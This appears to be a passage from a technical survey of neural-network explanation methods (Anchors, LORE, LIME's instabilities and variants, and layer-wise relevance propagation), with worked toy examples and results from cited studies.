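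The best anchor is the rule with the highest coverage among those that are precise enough. The algorithm begins with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each stage it keeps the ten most promising candidates, and it uses its queries mainly on the candidates that are hardest to rank. It can only estimate precision from samples, so it accepts a rule when the precision is above the threshold with high probability. Measuring coverage can take a lot of computation for text, and *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) notes that the default software looks for the shortest rule instead, because short rules tend to cover more. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by reusing and adapting rules found earlier.

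Anchors can expose strange behaviour. For a model that answered questions about a photograph, one anchor was the word "What". When a question began with "What", the model nearly always answered "dog", even when the rest was nonsense about toenails and flowcharts.

Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 students to predict what models would do on new inputs, and to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. On income data, after one explanation each, students with an anchor attempted 43.1% of the cases and got all of them right. Students with a LIME explanation attempted 89.2% and got 68.3% of those right. Per 100 cases, that is about 43 right answers and no wrong ones with anchors, against about 61 right and 28 wrong with LIME. Anchors are therefore better when a wrong guess would do serious harm. But after a second explanation on the same data, students got slightly fewer of their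 attempted cases right with anchors (87.4%) than with LIME (89.9%).

Near a decision boundary, an anchor can become too specific to be useful. For example, a model gave one man a probability of only 0.57 of earning more than $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction needed nine conditions, including his country, race, occupation and age group. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME may be more informative in such cases.

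### LORE: what would have to change?

Someone refused a loan may care more about what would reverse the refusal than about which facts were enough for it. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduces LORE, a method designed to answer both questions for tabular data.

LORE builds its neighbourhood with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates over several generations. It starts with copies of the input, mixes values between them, changes some values at random, and keeps the candidates with the highest fitness. One run looks for inputs that get the same decision as the original:

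fitness(z) = [1 if the decision is the same] + (1 − d(x, z)) − [1 if z is identical to x]

where d is a distance between 0 and 1. Another run rewards a different decision instead. Together they produce a balanced set of nearby inputs from both sides of the boundary, whereas LIME's random alterations may hardly ever cross it. LORE then trains a decision tree on this set, with the network's decisions as the labels.

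In one example from the LORE paper, the tree refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The path through the tree gives the rule "if age is at most 25, job is clerk and income is at most 900, then deny". To find *counterfactual rules*, LORE takes the paths that end in "grant" and keeps those that require the fewest changes. Two paths remain here, and each requires one change, either an income above 900 or a different type of job. Not every counterfactual rule is advice that a person can follow. Another example in the paper includes a change of race, which no applicant can act on but an auditor would want to know about.

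Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on three datasets about people's income, credit and criminal records. The trees matched the models' decisions with a score of 0.993 out of 1, but on the same inputs the trees had learned from. A harder test is to make the change that a counterfactual rule recommends and check whether the model's decision changes. It did so only 58.8% of the time, so an applicant who followed LORE's advice would have had a good chance of being refused again. The alternative neighbourhoods the researchers tried did worse, at 34.9% to 50.1%.

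They also conclude that LORE outperforms LIME. For neural networks, the results are mixed on the most basic measure, whether the surrogate agrees with the network on the input it explains. LORE agreed more often on the criminal records (98.7% against 90.2%), but LIME agreed more often on credit (100% against 98.0%) and income (99.8% against 91.8%).

### Different questions about the same output

For network A at (1, 0), neither input value is enough on its own to guarantee an output of 1. If the four binary inputs are equally likely, the rules "x1 = 1" and "x2 = 0" each have a precision of 50%. The only anchor is "x1 = 1 and x2 = 0", which has a coverage of 25%. LORE gives the same rule if its tree separates all four inputs, and also shows that changing either value would turn the output to 0.

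| Method | Question | Answer for A at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, a = 0.1 | How does the output tend to change when one input changes nearby? | +0.82 for x1, −0.82 for x2 |
| KernelSHAP, baseline (0, 0) | How much of the difference from the baseline output is due to each input? | 1 for x1, 0 for x2 |
| Anchors | Which conditions are enough to keep the output the same? | x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 |
| LORE | Which rule applies here, and what is the smallest change that would alter the result? | The same rule; x1 = 0 or x2 = 1 would give 0 |

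These calculations would all give the same answers for network B, because they use only the four binary inputs. KernelSHAP gives the two networks different shares if the baseline is (0.5, 0.5), the average of those inputs. A returns 0 at that baseline, and each input gets a share of 0.5. B already returns 1 there, and both shares are 0. Sarpong and Commey list the average among the common choices of baseline, so an investigator could easily get this result without meaning to test unfamiliar inputs. The difference in shares comes entirely from the networks' outputs at the baseline, which was never in the training data.

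## When does a local surrogate misdescribe the network?

There is little reason to trust a local surrogate on a neural network if it misdescribes even a linear model. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) tested LIME this way by deriving the exact coefficients it returns for a linear model of tabular data. LIME finds the features that the model uses and ignores the others, but with some neighbourhood sizes an important feature can disappear from the explanation. Other errors come from the random choice of altered inputs, from inputs that the network would never receive in use, and from the linear form of the surrogate.

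### Neighbourhoods that hide a feature

For tabular data, LIME divides each feature's range into bins, by default four that each hold a quarter of the data. A feature's flag is 1 if the altered copy falls into the same bin as the original input, and 0 otherwise. Each coefficient therefore compares copies inside the bin with copies outside it. For a linear model in which feature j has slope a_j, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula amounts to

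coefficient_j = a_j·(average of x_j inside the bin − average of x_j outside it)

where copies near the input count for more in both averages. If the averages are equal, the coefficient is zero, however steep the slope.

In one test, the model was f(x) = 10·x1 − 10·x2, and it ignored eight other input features. At a kernel width of 1, the local surrogate's coefficients were about 11.4 for x1 and −4.1 for x2, although the model's two slopes are equally steep. The coefficients of the other eight features were close to zero. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x2 vanished too.

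A smaller example is the model f(x) = x, whose single feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The input is 0.5, which falls in the bin from 0 to 0.67.

| Kernel width | Average inside the bin | Average outside the bin | LIME's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.65 | −0.27 |
| 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | +0.13 |

The model's slope is +1 in every row. With the narrow kernel, most of the weight outside the bin falls on copies just above 0.67, so being inside the bin goes with a lower output. With the wide kernel, copies below 0 carry more weight, which reverses the sign of the surrogate's coefficient.

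Garreau and von Luxburg had simplified LIME slightly for this analysis. Their follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), covers the default software, which measures distance by counting the features that have changed bin. In this version, the kernel width doesn't affect the explanation of a linear model, but the number of bins does. Suppose a feature's values are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the input's value is 1. With four bins, values in the input's bin average 2.5 and those in the other bins average −0.83, so the feature's coefficient in the explanation is 3.33 times its slope in the model. With five bins, both averages are 0, so the coefficient is 0 whatever the slope. The kernel width does affect explanations of non-linear models. For a model trained on wine data, one coefficient changed sign as the width increased.

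Bins are a problem only for tabular data, since a word or an image patch is either present or absent. The theoretical results for text and images are more encouraging, at least for large samples. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) finds that LIME gives meaningful explanations of linear models and simple decision trees. According to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), LIME's coefficients for smooth models resemble integrated gradients summed over each patch. Integrated gradients accumulate the network's slopes along a path from a baseline to the input.

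Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a wide kernel for tabular data and consider LIME's default satisfactory. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu argue in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* that the default width, which grows with the number of features, is too wide to count as local. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) add in *Statistical stability indices for LIME* that when there are many features, an input's nearest and farthest neighbours are almost equally far away, so the kernel gives them nearly the same weight. On a credit model with 100 variables, LIME gave almost all of them similar, small coefficients. No width is safe in general, so a sensible precaution is to repeat the fit at several widths and distrust any coefficient that changes sign.

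### Centring the neighbourhood somewhere else

Narrowing the kernel may not help much if the neighbourhood is in the wrong place. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) trained a random forest to separate two interlocking crescents of points. LIME's boundaries had similar slopes around three different inputs, although the forest's own boundary ran in different directions near them. LIME samples the whole range of the data, so features that matter everywhere can hide those that matter only near the input.

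Laugel and colleagues instead search outwards from the input until they find the closest point that gets a different decision. They draw samples evenly from a ball around that point and fit the surrogate to those. They measured how well each surrogate separated the forest's two decisions close to the original input, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On credit data, LIME scored 0.67 with its default kernel and 0.70 with a narrower one, while the new method scored 0.85. On three other real datasets, the new method beat default LIME by 0.10 to 0.15.

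These tests used random forests, but the method needs only the model's decisions, so it can also be applied to networks. However, a surrogate centred on the boundary describes what separates this input from the nearest one with a different result. If the input is far from any boundary, that description may be a poor guide to how the score responds to small changes in the input itself.

### Different explanations on repeated runs

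LIME draws new altered copies of the input every time it runs, which *OptiLIME* (2020) identifies as the main source of its instability. In *S-LIME* (2021), Zhou, Hooker and Wang used LIME to explain the same breast cancer prediction 100 times, with 1,000 copies and the top five features per run. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied.

The trouble starts when two features have nearly equal claims to a place in the explanation. LIME usually adds features one at a time, each time taking the one that correlates best with whatever the surrogate has not yet accounted for. If the top two candidates are close, chance decides. Zhou and colleagues therefore test whether the leader would probably still lead in a fresh sample. If the test fails, they enlarge the sample to

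n′ = n·(Z_α / Z_p)²

where n is the current sample size, p is the test's p-value, α is the required significance level, and Z converts each of these probabilities into a number of standard deviations. With n = 1,000, p = 0.2 and α = 0.05, the next attempt needs about 3,800 copies. They also set a maximum, because no sample is large enough to separate two features that matter equally.

Larger samples make LIME slower. *BayLIME* (2020) notes that querying the model takes up most of LIME's running time, and that using fewer queries makes repeated explanations less consistent. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficients settle at fixed values as the sample grows. With a narrow kernel, however, the number of copies required rises steeply with the number of features, so making an explanation more local can make it less stable.

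*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) suggests fixing the random seed, the number that determines which copies LIME draws, or using a deterministic sampling method. A fixed seed makes the explanation repeatable, but a different seed might give a different one. DLIME, a deterministic variant, clusters the training data and fits the surrogate to the real examples in the input's cluster instead of to random copies. This gives the same explanation every time, although Visani and colleagues warn that the fit may be poor where there are few training examples.

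*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* compares variants like this one on eight tabular datasets. It includes GLIME, which draws copies close to the input instead of drawing them widely and giving distant ones less weight. Stability here is the average similarity between coefficients from repeated runs, with a maximum of 1. Fidelity is the surrogate's R² against the network's outputs.

| Method | Breast cancer: stability | Breast cancer: fidelity | California house prices: stability | California house prices: fidelity |
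|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.997 | 0.527 | 0.999 | 0.297 |
| DLIME | 1.000 | 0.435 | 1.000 | 0.260 |
| GLIME | 0.996 | 0.825 | 0.999 | 0.465 |

DLIME had lower fidelity than GLIME on all eight datasets. On the house-price data, ordinary LIME's explanations were almost perfectly stable but still described the network poorly.

LIME's stability score of 0.997 on breast cancer data seems to conflict with the changing features that Zhou and colleagues saw. One likely reason is that the score compares whole lists of coefficients, in which a few large ones dominate, whereas Zhou and colleagues looked at which features made the top five. Visani and colleagues propose separate indices for features and coefficients. The first is the share of features that two runs have in common, averaged over all pairs of runs, so two runs that share four of their five features score 80%. The second checks whether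 a feature's coefficients agree across runs, within statistical error.

### Inputs that the network never meets

Even a perfectly stable surrogate may describe the network's behaviour on inputs that do not occur in practice. To generate its samples, LIME deletes words from text, greys out patches of images, and draws each feature of tabular data independently. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that the tabular samples therefore lose all correlations between features.

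Suppose network A runs only on data in which x1 and x2 are equal, so it always returns 0. To explain the output at (1, 1), LIME changes one input at a time and gets an output of 1. With a kernel that multiplies the weight by 0.1 for each changed input, both inputs receive a slope of −0.82. The slopes fairly describe A's arithmetic near (1, 1), but someone using them to understand how A behaves in use would wrongly expect its output to vary.

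Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a biased model can appear unbiased because the altered inputs used to fit the surrogate differ from real ones.

An obvious fix is to draw the copies from a distribution closer to the real data. GMM-LIME models the data as a set of overlapping clusters and samples from the one that contains the input. MPS-LIME accounts for dependencies between features, and CVAE-LIME trains a second neural network to generate the samples. Each method adds choices, such as the number of clusters or the design of the generating network, and a poor model of the data will still produce unrealistic samples. These methods also need data to learn from, which an outside auditor may not have.

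If LIME sampled only realistic inputs in the example above, every output would be 0 and it would fit a flat surrogate. That surrogate would describe A's behavior in use correctly but hide the subtraction. When two features always move together, realistic samples cannot show which of them the network relies on. Telling them apart requires off-distribution inputs, in which one feature changes without the other. Someone who wants to know whether a lending model uses race or only something correlated with it may therefore need unrealistic inputs, while someone who wants to describe its ordinary decisions should avoid them.

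So far, realistic sampling has not reliably improved fidelity. In the comparison on eight datasets, GMM-LIME scored below ordinary LIME on seven, while MeLIME, which also samples realistic data, scored above ordinary LIME on five. The comparison measured fidelity on randomly altered copies of the inputs, so it doesn't show which surrogate best matches the network on real data.

### Surrogates that can bend

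No linear surrogate can match network A on all four binary inputs (x1, x2), even with better samples. A two-level decision tree can, and so can the formula x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2. Several recent methods extend LIME to use more flexible surrogates like these.

Shrestha and colleagues use splines, which are built from pieces such as max(0, age − 40). This piece is 0 up to age 40 and rises steadily after that. Products of pieces can represent interactions. They combine splines with a sampling method that draws copies directly from a ball around the input. In tests on five tabular datasets, with three types of model and six kernel widths, the error was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's. It was 32% lower than that of LEMON, which uses the same sampling method with a linear surrogate.

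LEMON's own error was already 47% lower than LIME's, so most of the improvement came from the sampling. The results for neural networks at LIME's default width show this more clearly. The table gives the typical error in the predicted probability.

| Dataset | LIME | LEMON (linear) | Splines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| Diabetes | 0.242 | 0.145 | 0.139 |
| Breast cancer | 0.985 | 0.228 | 0.287 |
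| Credit | 0.650 | 0.321 | 0.308 |
| Liver disease | 0.471 | 0.297 | 0.269 |

Splines helped substantially on the wine data, made little difference on diabetes and credit, and did worse than LEMON on breast cancer. They helped more on random forests, where their error was 27% to 48% lower than LEMON's at the same width. The LIME column is also a weak baseline, because LIME's error is above 0.5 on two of the five datasets, and a surrogate that always outputs 0.5 cannot have an error that high.

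*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* starts with an ordinary decision tree, replaces its yes-or-no tests with gradual ones, and adjusts all of them together by gradient descent. The target was a network with four hidden layers. These are the fidelity scores (R²) on four of the eight datasets:

| Dataset | LIME (linear) | GLIME (linear) | Ordinary tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
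| California house prices | 0.297 | 0.465 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.510 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.907 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames house prices | 0.865 | 0.913 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The California figures are good evidence that a linear surrogate can be too simple, because better sampling alone raised fidelity only to 0.465. An ordinary tree already achieved most of the gain. On the Ames data, both trees did worse than either linear method. The neural tree was also less stable on the digits, scoring 0.816 compared with 0.980 for ordinary LIME. The study suggests that this variation may raise the chance of finding the most faithful explanation, but someone who runs the method once cannot know whether they have found it.

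SLIME, which is unrelated to S-LIME, fits a formula. It trains on a mixture of the input's nearest real neighbours and artificial points around it, which also helps keep the surrogate close to the data. Tan and colleagues compared SLIME with LIME in the benchmark for their SymTorch package, using networks with two hidden layers and five inputs from each of eight datasets. SLIME usually approximated the network much more closely, but at one input from an income dataset, LIME matched the network's probabilities almost exactly and SLIME did not.

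On California house prices, LIME's R² ranged from −6.6 to −74, against −0.18 to 0.81 for SLIME. These scores are weaker evidence against linear surrogates than they seem, because a least-squares line has an R² of at least 0 on the inputs it was fitted to. A score of −74 on fresh inputs from the same neighbourhood would be very unlikely, so LIME's default settings must have fitted the line to a different neighbourhood from the one tested. A fair test would compare SLIME's formulas with a linear model fitted to the same points. SLIME's R² was negative at three of the five inputs, so a constant would have done better there.

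### How much readability is lost?

None of these three studies tested whether people understand the new surrogates. Shrestha and colleagues state that splines are about as interpretable as linear regression. That is plausible for a spline with a few pieces and clear thresholds, but less so for one with many pieces multiplied together. Their method also adds up the coefficients to give each feature or interaction a single score. That score is easy to read, but it omits the thresholds that made the surrogate more accurate than a linear one.

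A reader can still trace a path from the top of a neural tree to a leaf, but that path is only part of the calculation. The tree's tests are gradual, so other branches also contribute to the answer. In these experiments, an input 0.5 above a threshold gets a value of 0.46, where a strict test would give 1.

SLIME's formulas for the California data show the trade-off most clearly. The shortest is −0.36·x2 + 1.43·x0/x5, where x2 is the average number of rooms, x0 is the median income and x5 is the average household size. It is easy to understand because the predicted price rises with income per person and falls with the number of rooms, but its R² is −0.17. The formula with an R² of 0.81 uses five of the eight features, and one of its terms is the reciprocal of latitude minus 2.27 times income.

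## How does layer-wise relevance propagation trace an output back to the input?

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for image classifiers, where people can view each pixel's share of the score as a relevance map over the image. LRP doesn't fit a second model, so it needs no neighbourhood or random samples.

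### The basic rule

When a network runs, unit j passes its activation a_j times the weight w_jk to unit k in the next layer. LRP counts that product as j's contribution to k, and works as follows:

1. Run the network on the input and keep every activation.
2. Choose an output score, usually that of the predicted class before softmax. This score is the relevance of its output unit, and every other output unit gets 0.
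3. Divide each unit's relevance among the units below it, in proportion to their contributions.
4. Add up what each lower unit has received, and go down another layer.

As a formula, the relevance of unit j is

R_j = Σ_k (a_j·w_jk / z_k)·R_k

z_k = b_k + Σ_j a_j·w_jk

where z_k is the total that unit k computes before its ReLU, including its bias b_k. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, still start from essentially this rule, though models of that kind need further rules for their other components.

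Network A returns 1 for the input (x1, x2) = (2, 1). Its first hidden unit computes 2 − 1 = 1, and its second computes 1 − 2 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The first hidden unit therefore gets all of the output's relevance. Its two inputs contribute 2·1 = 2 and 1·(−1) = −1 to its total of 1, so x1 receives a relevance of +2 and x2 receives −1. The negative sign means x2 lowered the output.

The shares add up to the output at every stage. Bach and colleagues make this conservation property the main requirement of LRP:

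f(x) = … = Σ_k R_k = Σ_j R_j = … = Σ_i R_i

where f(x) is the output score and the last sum runs over the inputs.

Conservation is a weak test of an explanation. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point out that one could spread the score evenly over all pixels, or give all of it to the first pixel, and still conserve it. In a subtler example from Bach and colleagues, each input gets a share proportional to the absolute size of its contribution. At (2, 1) that would give x1 two thirds and x2 one third, which hides that x2 lowered the score. They consider such an explanation unrealistic for many classification problems. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, nevertheless suggest the same division for the places where a network adds two quantities. Both are forms of LRP, because Bach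 and colleagues define the method by its constraints and accept that different algorithms can satisfy them.

### A share of the score is not a forecast

At (1, 0), network A also returns 1. The first hidden unit again gets all the relevance, and the inputs contribute 1·1 = 1 and 0·(−1) = 0 to it, so their relevances are 1 and 0. Yet setting x2 to 1 would change the output to 0. LRP divides up the score the network actually produced, and x2 added nothing to it because its value was 0. LRP does not show what would happen if x2 changed, which LORE's counterfactual rules address.

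Conversely, an input can have a large relevance even when removing it doesn't change the output. At (2, 1), x1 has a relevance of 2, but setting x1 to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the second hidden unit switches on as the first switches off.

The shares also depend on how the inputs are coded. Suppose an engineer records x2 − 1 instead of x2 and adjusts the biases so that network A computes the same outputs. The input (1, 0) becomes (1, −1), and the first hidden unit now has a bias of −1. Its total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so both inputs get a relevance of 1 and the bias gets −1. The second input's relevance has risen from 0 to 1, matching the first's, although the network's outputs haven't changed. In an image, the basic rule gives black pixels no relevance if they are coded as 0, but may give them a lot if they are coded as −1.

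### What happens to the biases

A bias contributes to z_k but is not a unit in the layer below, so its share goes to no input. If unit k has relevance R_k, the units below it receive

R_k·(1 − b_k/z_k)

in total. The bias absorbs the rest, or injects extra relevance if b_k/z_k is negative. With non-zero biases, conservation therefore holds only if one counts the biases' shares too.

Network B returns −1 at (2, 1). Its hidden activations are 3 and 2, and their relevances are their contributions to the output, 3 and −4. The first unit passes 2 to x1 and 1 to x2. The second unit's weighted inputs and bias sum to 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, so it passes −4 to x1, −2 to x2 and +2 to its bias. The total relevance is −2 for x1, −1 for x2 and +2 for the bias.

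Bach and colleagues also mention spreading a bias's share over the units below, and one version of their rule has no bias in the denominator at all. All three treatments account for the output of −1:

| Treatment of the bias | x1 | x2 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bias keeps its share | −2 | −1 | +2 |
| The inputs split the bias's share equally | −1 | 0 | – |
| The denominator leaves the bias out | −0.67 | −0.33 | – |

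A single bias of −1 can determine whether x2 appears to matter, so anyone comparing two relevance maps needs to know how each treated the biases.

### The epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules

The basic rule divides by z_k, which can be close to zero when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. At (1, 0.9), for example, network B's hidden units contribute 1.9 and −1.8, for an output of 0.1. Their shares are 19 and −18 times the relevance being divided. The *epsilon rule* moves the denominator away from zero:

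R_j = Σ_k (a_j·w_jk / (z_k + ε·sign(z_k)))·R_k

where ε is a positive number and sign(z_k) is 1 or −1. With ε = 0.1, the denominator in this example doubles and the hidden units get 0.95 and −0.9 instead of 1.9 and −1.8. The total falls from 0.1 to 0.05, so the rule gives up some conservation. As Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, explain, the lost relevance comes mainly from units with weak or contradictory contributions, which makes the map sparser.

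The *gamma rule* tackles the large shares of opposite sign themselves. It comes from Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, an overview of the method. It increases every positive weight before dividing the relevance:

R_j = Σ_k (a_j·(w_jk + γ·w⁺_jk) / Σ_j a_j·(w_jk + γ·w⁺_jk))·R_k

where w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Biases, if there are any, get the same treatment. For network A at (2, 1), applying the rule to the lower layer with γ = 1 changes the first hidden unit's weights from 1 and −1 to 2 and −1. The contributions become 4 and −1, with a total of 3, so the relevances are 4/3 and −1/3.

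| γ | Relevance of x1 | Relevance of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (basic rule) | 2 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 1.67 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 1.05 | −0.05 |
| Very large | 1 | 0 |

The *alpha-beta rule* handles positive and negative contributions separately, so that a user can set their balance without losing relevance to a stabilizer:

R_j = Σ_k (α·(a_j·w_jk)⁺ / Σ_j (a_j·w_jk)⁺ − β·(a_j·w_jk)⁻ / Σ_j (a_j·w_jk)⁻)·R_k

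with α − β = 1, where the superscripts mark positive and negative parts. (Bach and colleagues write the same rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1.) With α = 1 and β = 0, negative contributions get nothing, which is also the limit of the gamma rule. With α = 2 and β = 1, the answer at (2, 1) is 2 and −1, but it matches the basic rule only by coincidence. At (3, 1), where network A returns 2, the basic rule gives 3 and −1 while this one gives 4 and −2.

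Changing the rule in the gamma table moved the relevance of x2 from −1 to 0, although the input, the network and the output stayed the same. Someone who saw only the last row would not learn that x2 had lowered the score. The choice of rule is part of the explanation, so a relevance map published without stating its rule is incomplete.

### Different rules at different depths

In practice, people rarely use one rule for a whole network. Montavon (2016), in *Tutorial*, a guide to programming LRP that was updated in 2019, applies it to VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights. The network gave a photograph a score of 11.0 for "castle" and 9.5 for "church". Montavon starts with a relevance of 11.0 on "castle" and 0 on the other 999 classes, then works down with these rules:

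| Part of the network | Rule |
|---|---|
| Dense layers at the top | Basic rule |
| Upper convolutional layers | Epsilon, with ε set to a quarter of the typical size of the layer's totals |
| Lower convolutional layers | Gamma, with γ = 0.25 |
| Pixels | A separate rule for inputs with fixed limits |

The outline of the castle gets positive relevance, and a traffic sign gets negative relevance. The calculation starts from the castle score alone, so the map is about why that score was 11.0, not why "castle" scored higher than "church".

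Samek and colleagues argue that the basic rule can handle the top layers because these compute a fairly simple function of their inputs. For the lower layers, they prefer rules that favour positive contributions and spread relevance over groups of pixels, because the many stacked convolutional layers make it hard to isolate the effect of one pixel.

Network A is a small example of the problem. At (1, 0.99) its output is 0.01, and the basic rule gives relevances of 1 and −0.99. At (0.99, 1) the output is again 0.01, but the relevances are −0.99 and 1. A tiny change in the input has reversed both signs, and each relevance is about a hundred times larger in magnitude than the output. With α = 1 and β = 0, the relevances are 0.01 and 0 at the first input, and 0 and 0.01 at the second. A deep network has a very large number of points where the relevances switch like this, and the resulting maps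 can look like noise.

There is no single agreed way to choose the propagation rule for each layer. For tissue images, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses the epsilon rule in the final dense layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, Samek and colleagues suggest starting with α = 1 and β = 0 in every hidden layer, since this leaves no parameters to tune, but they report that it tends to highlight too much on typical image classifiers. If a measure of explanation quality is available, they suggest trying several combinations of rules and keeping the one that scores best. That seems reasonable, provided the measure tracks faithfulness and not merely how tidy the map looks.

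Some components need their own rules for distributing relevance. A max-pooling layer passes on only the largest of several activations. Samek and colleagues allow all the layer's relevance to go to that activation, whereas Montavon's guide treats the layer as an average. LSTMs, a type of network for sequences, multiply a signal by a "gate" that controls how much of it passes through. Since neither factor is a fixed weight, researchers have proposed giving all the relevance to the signal, half to each factor, or shares in proportion to the two activations. Samek and colleagues cite comparisons on standard LSTMs in which giving all the relevance to the signal worked clearly best.

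### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues chose their rules largely by judgement. Montavon and colleagues wanted to derive rules from a mathematical principle, and they used the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value and slopes at a reference point x̃:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σ_i (slope of f in direction i at x̃)·(x_i − x̃_i)

If x̃ is a *root point*, where f is 0, the terms of the sum divide f(x) among the inputs. Each input's share is a slope times the difference between its actual value and its value at x̃.

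Applying a Taylor expansion to a whole network in one step works badly. Finding a nearby root takes a long search, and Bach and colleagues warn that the root may look identical to the original image. The expansion also ignores curvature, which can account for much of the score. Deep Taylor decomposition instead expands each unit separately, where the function is only a weighted sum followed by a ReLU.

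Network A has exactly the form that Montavon and colleagues analyse first, a layer of ReLU units whose activations the output adds up. At (2, 1), the only active unit computes x1 − x2, with slopes of 1 and −1, and its roots are the points where x1 equals x2. Each rule corresponds to a different reference point:

| Rule | Reference point | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | (0, 0) | 2 | −1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.25 | (0.4, 0.2) | 1.6 | −0.8 |
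| Gamma, γ = 1 | (0.67, 0.67) | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Bounded inputs, from 0 to 2 | (1.33, 1.33) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Squared weights | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The epsilon rule's reference point is not quite a root, since the unit's value there is 0.2, which is the relevance that the rule loses. The last two rules come from Montavon and colleagues. The squared-weight rule uses the nearest root and divides relevance in proportion to w². The rule for bounded inputs, which Montavon's guide applies to pixels, keeps the reference point within the range of possible values.

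The signs conflict because they depend on the reference point, as the table shows. Compared with (0, 0), x2 is high, which lowers the score. Compared with (1.5, 1.5), x2 is low, which raises the score, so x2 gets a positive share. Bach and colleagues present it as an advantage that LRP, unlike a Taylor expansion, needs no second input for comparison. The calculation doesn't need one, but most of the rules still imply a comparison, and a reader who doesn't know the reference point can easily misread the sign of a share.

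The derivation rests on several assumptions:

- *The relevance of a hidden unit is its activation times a constant.* This is exact for network A, where the constant is 1. In deeper networks the factor depends on the other activations. Samek and colleagues argue that sums over many units dilute this dependence, so the factor is roughly constant near the actual input.
- *The biases are zero or negative.* Montavon and colleagues impose this condition on their one-layer network to guarantee that it has a root at the origin.
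- *Nothing in the input counts against the score.* Their own rules never give negative relevance when the score is positive. This suits a detector of objects, but it cannot show that a feature lowered a score.

The first assumption is the weakest. Even if the factor is nearly constant around the actual activations, the reference point can be far from them, as it is for the basic rule, and the argument gives little reason to expect the same factor there. In a layer with several active units, each unit also has its own reference point, so the map doesn't compare the input with any single alternative. Deep Taylor decomposition shows what a rule means for one unit, but it is far from proving that a map of a deep network is faithful.

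Montavon and colleagues confirmed the conservation property on a network with 400 hidden units that detected the digits 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit. The unit-by-unit rules kept all of the score, while a one-step expansion around a nearby root lost a large part of it.

### Why the basic rule equals gradient times input

The gradient of a network is the list of its output's slopes with respect to each input. In a ReLU network, the basic rule gives every input its slope multiplied by its value, as long as z_k includes the bias. To see why, write the relevance of each unit as its activation times some factor, R_k = a_k·c_k. For an active ReLU unit, a_k equals z_k, so the two cancel:

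R_j = Σ_k (a_j·w_jk / z_k)·a_k·c_k = a_j·Σ_k w_jk·c_k

The sum runs over the active units only, because inactive ones have no relevance. The factor for unit j is therefore c_j = Σ_k w_jk·c_k, and the factor for the output is 1. Those are the equations that backpropagation uses to calculate slopes. Each c is the slope of the output with respect to that unit, and at the input layer

R_i = x_i·(slope of f with respect to x_i)

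Network A's slopes at (2, 1) are 1 and −1, and multiplying them by the inputs gives relevances of 2 and −1. Network B's slopes there are both −1, which gives relevances of −2 and −1.

*Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) credits this result to Shrikumar and colleagues. The epsilon rule comes close to gradient times input when ε is small, and *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) treats the two methods as essentially the same in ReLU networks. *Robust Explainability* (2021) calls the epsilon rule a slightly modified form of gradient times input. The difference is larger with other activation functions. According to *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), the epsilon rule replaces the activation function's slope at z with the ratio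 of its output to z. For tanh, an S-shaped function through the origin, that ratio is the average slope between 0 and z.

This result weakens a common argument for LRP. Lee and Millan Arias contrast gradients, which measure local sensitivity, with LRP, which decomposes the actual prediction. But in a ReLU network, the basic rule just multiplies the gradient by the input. Noise in a deep network's gradients therefore carries over to the basic rule, as Samek and colleagues acknowledge, so any advantage in stability has to come from the other rules.

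Multiplying by the input still changes the explanation. At (1, 0), network A's relevances of 1 and 0 add up to its score, but its slopes of 1 and −1 do not. However, only the slopes show that raising x2 would lower the output.

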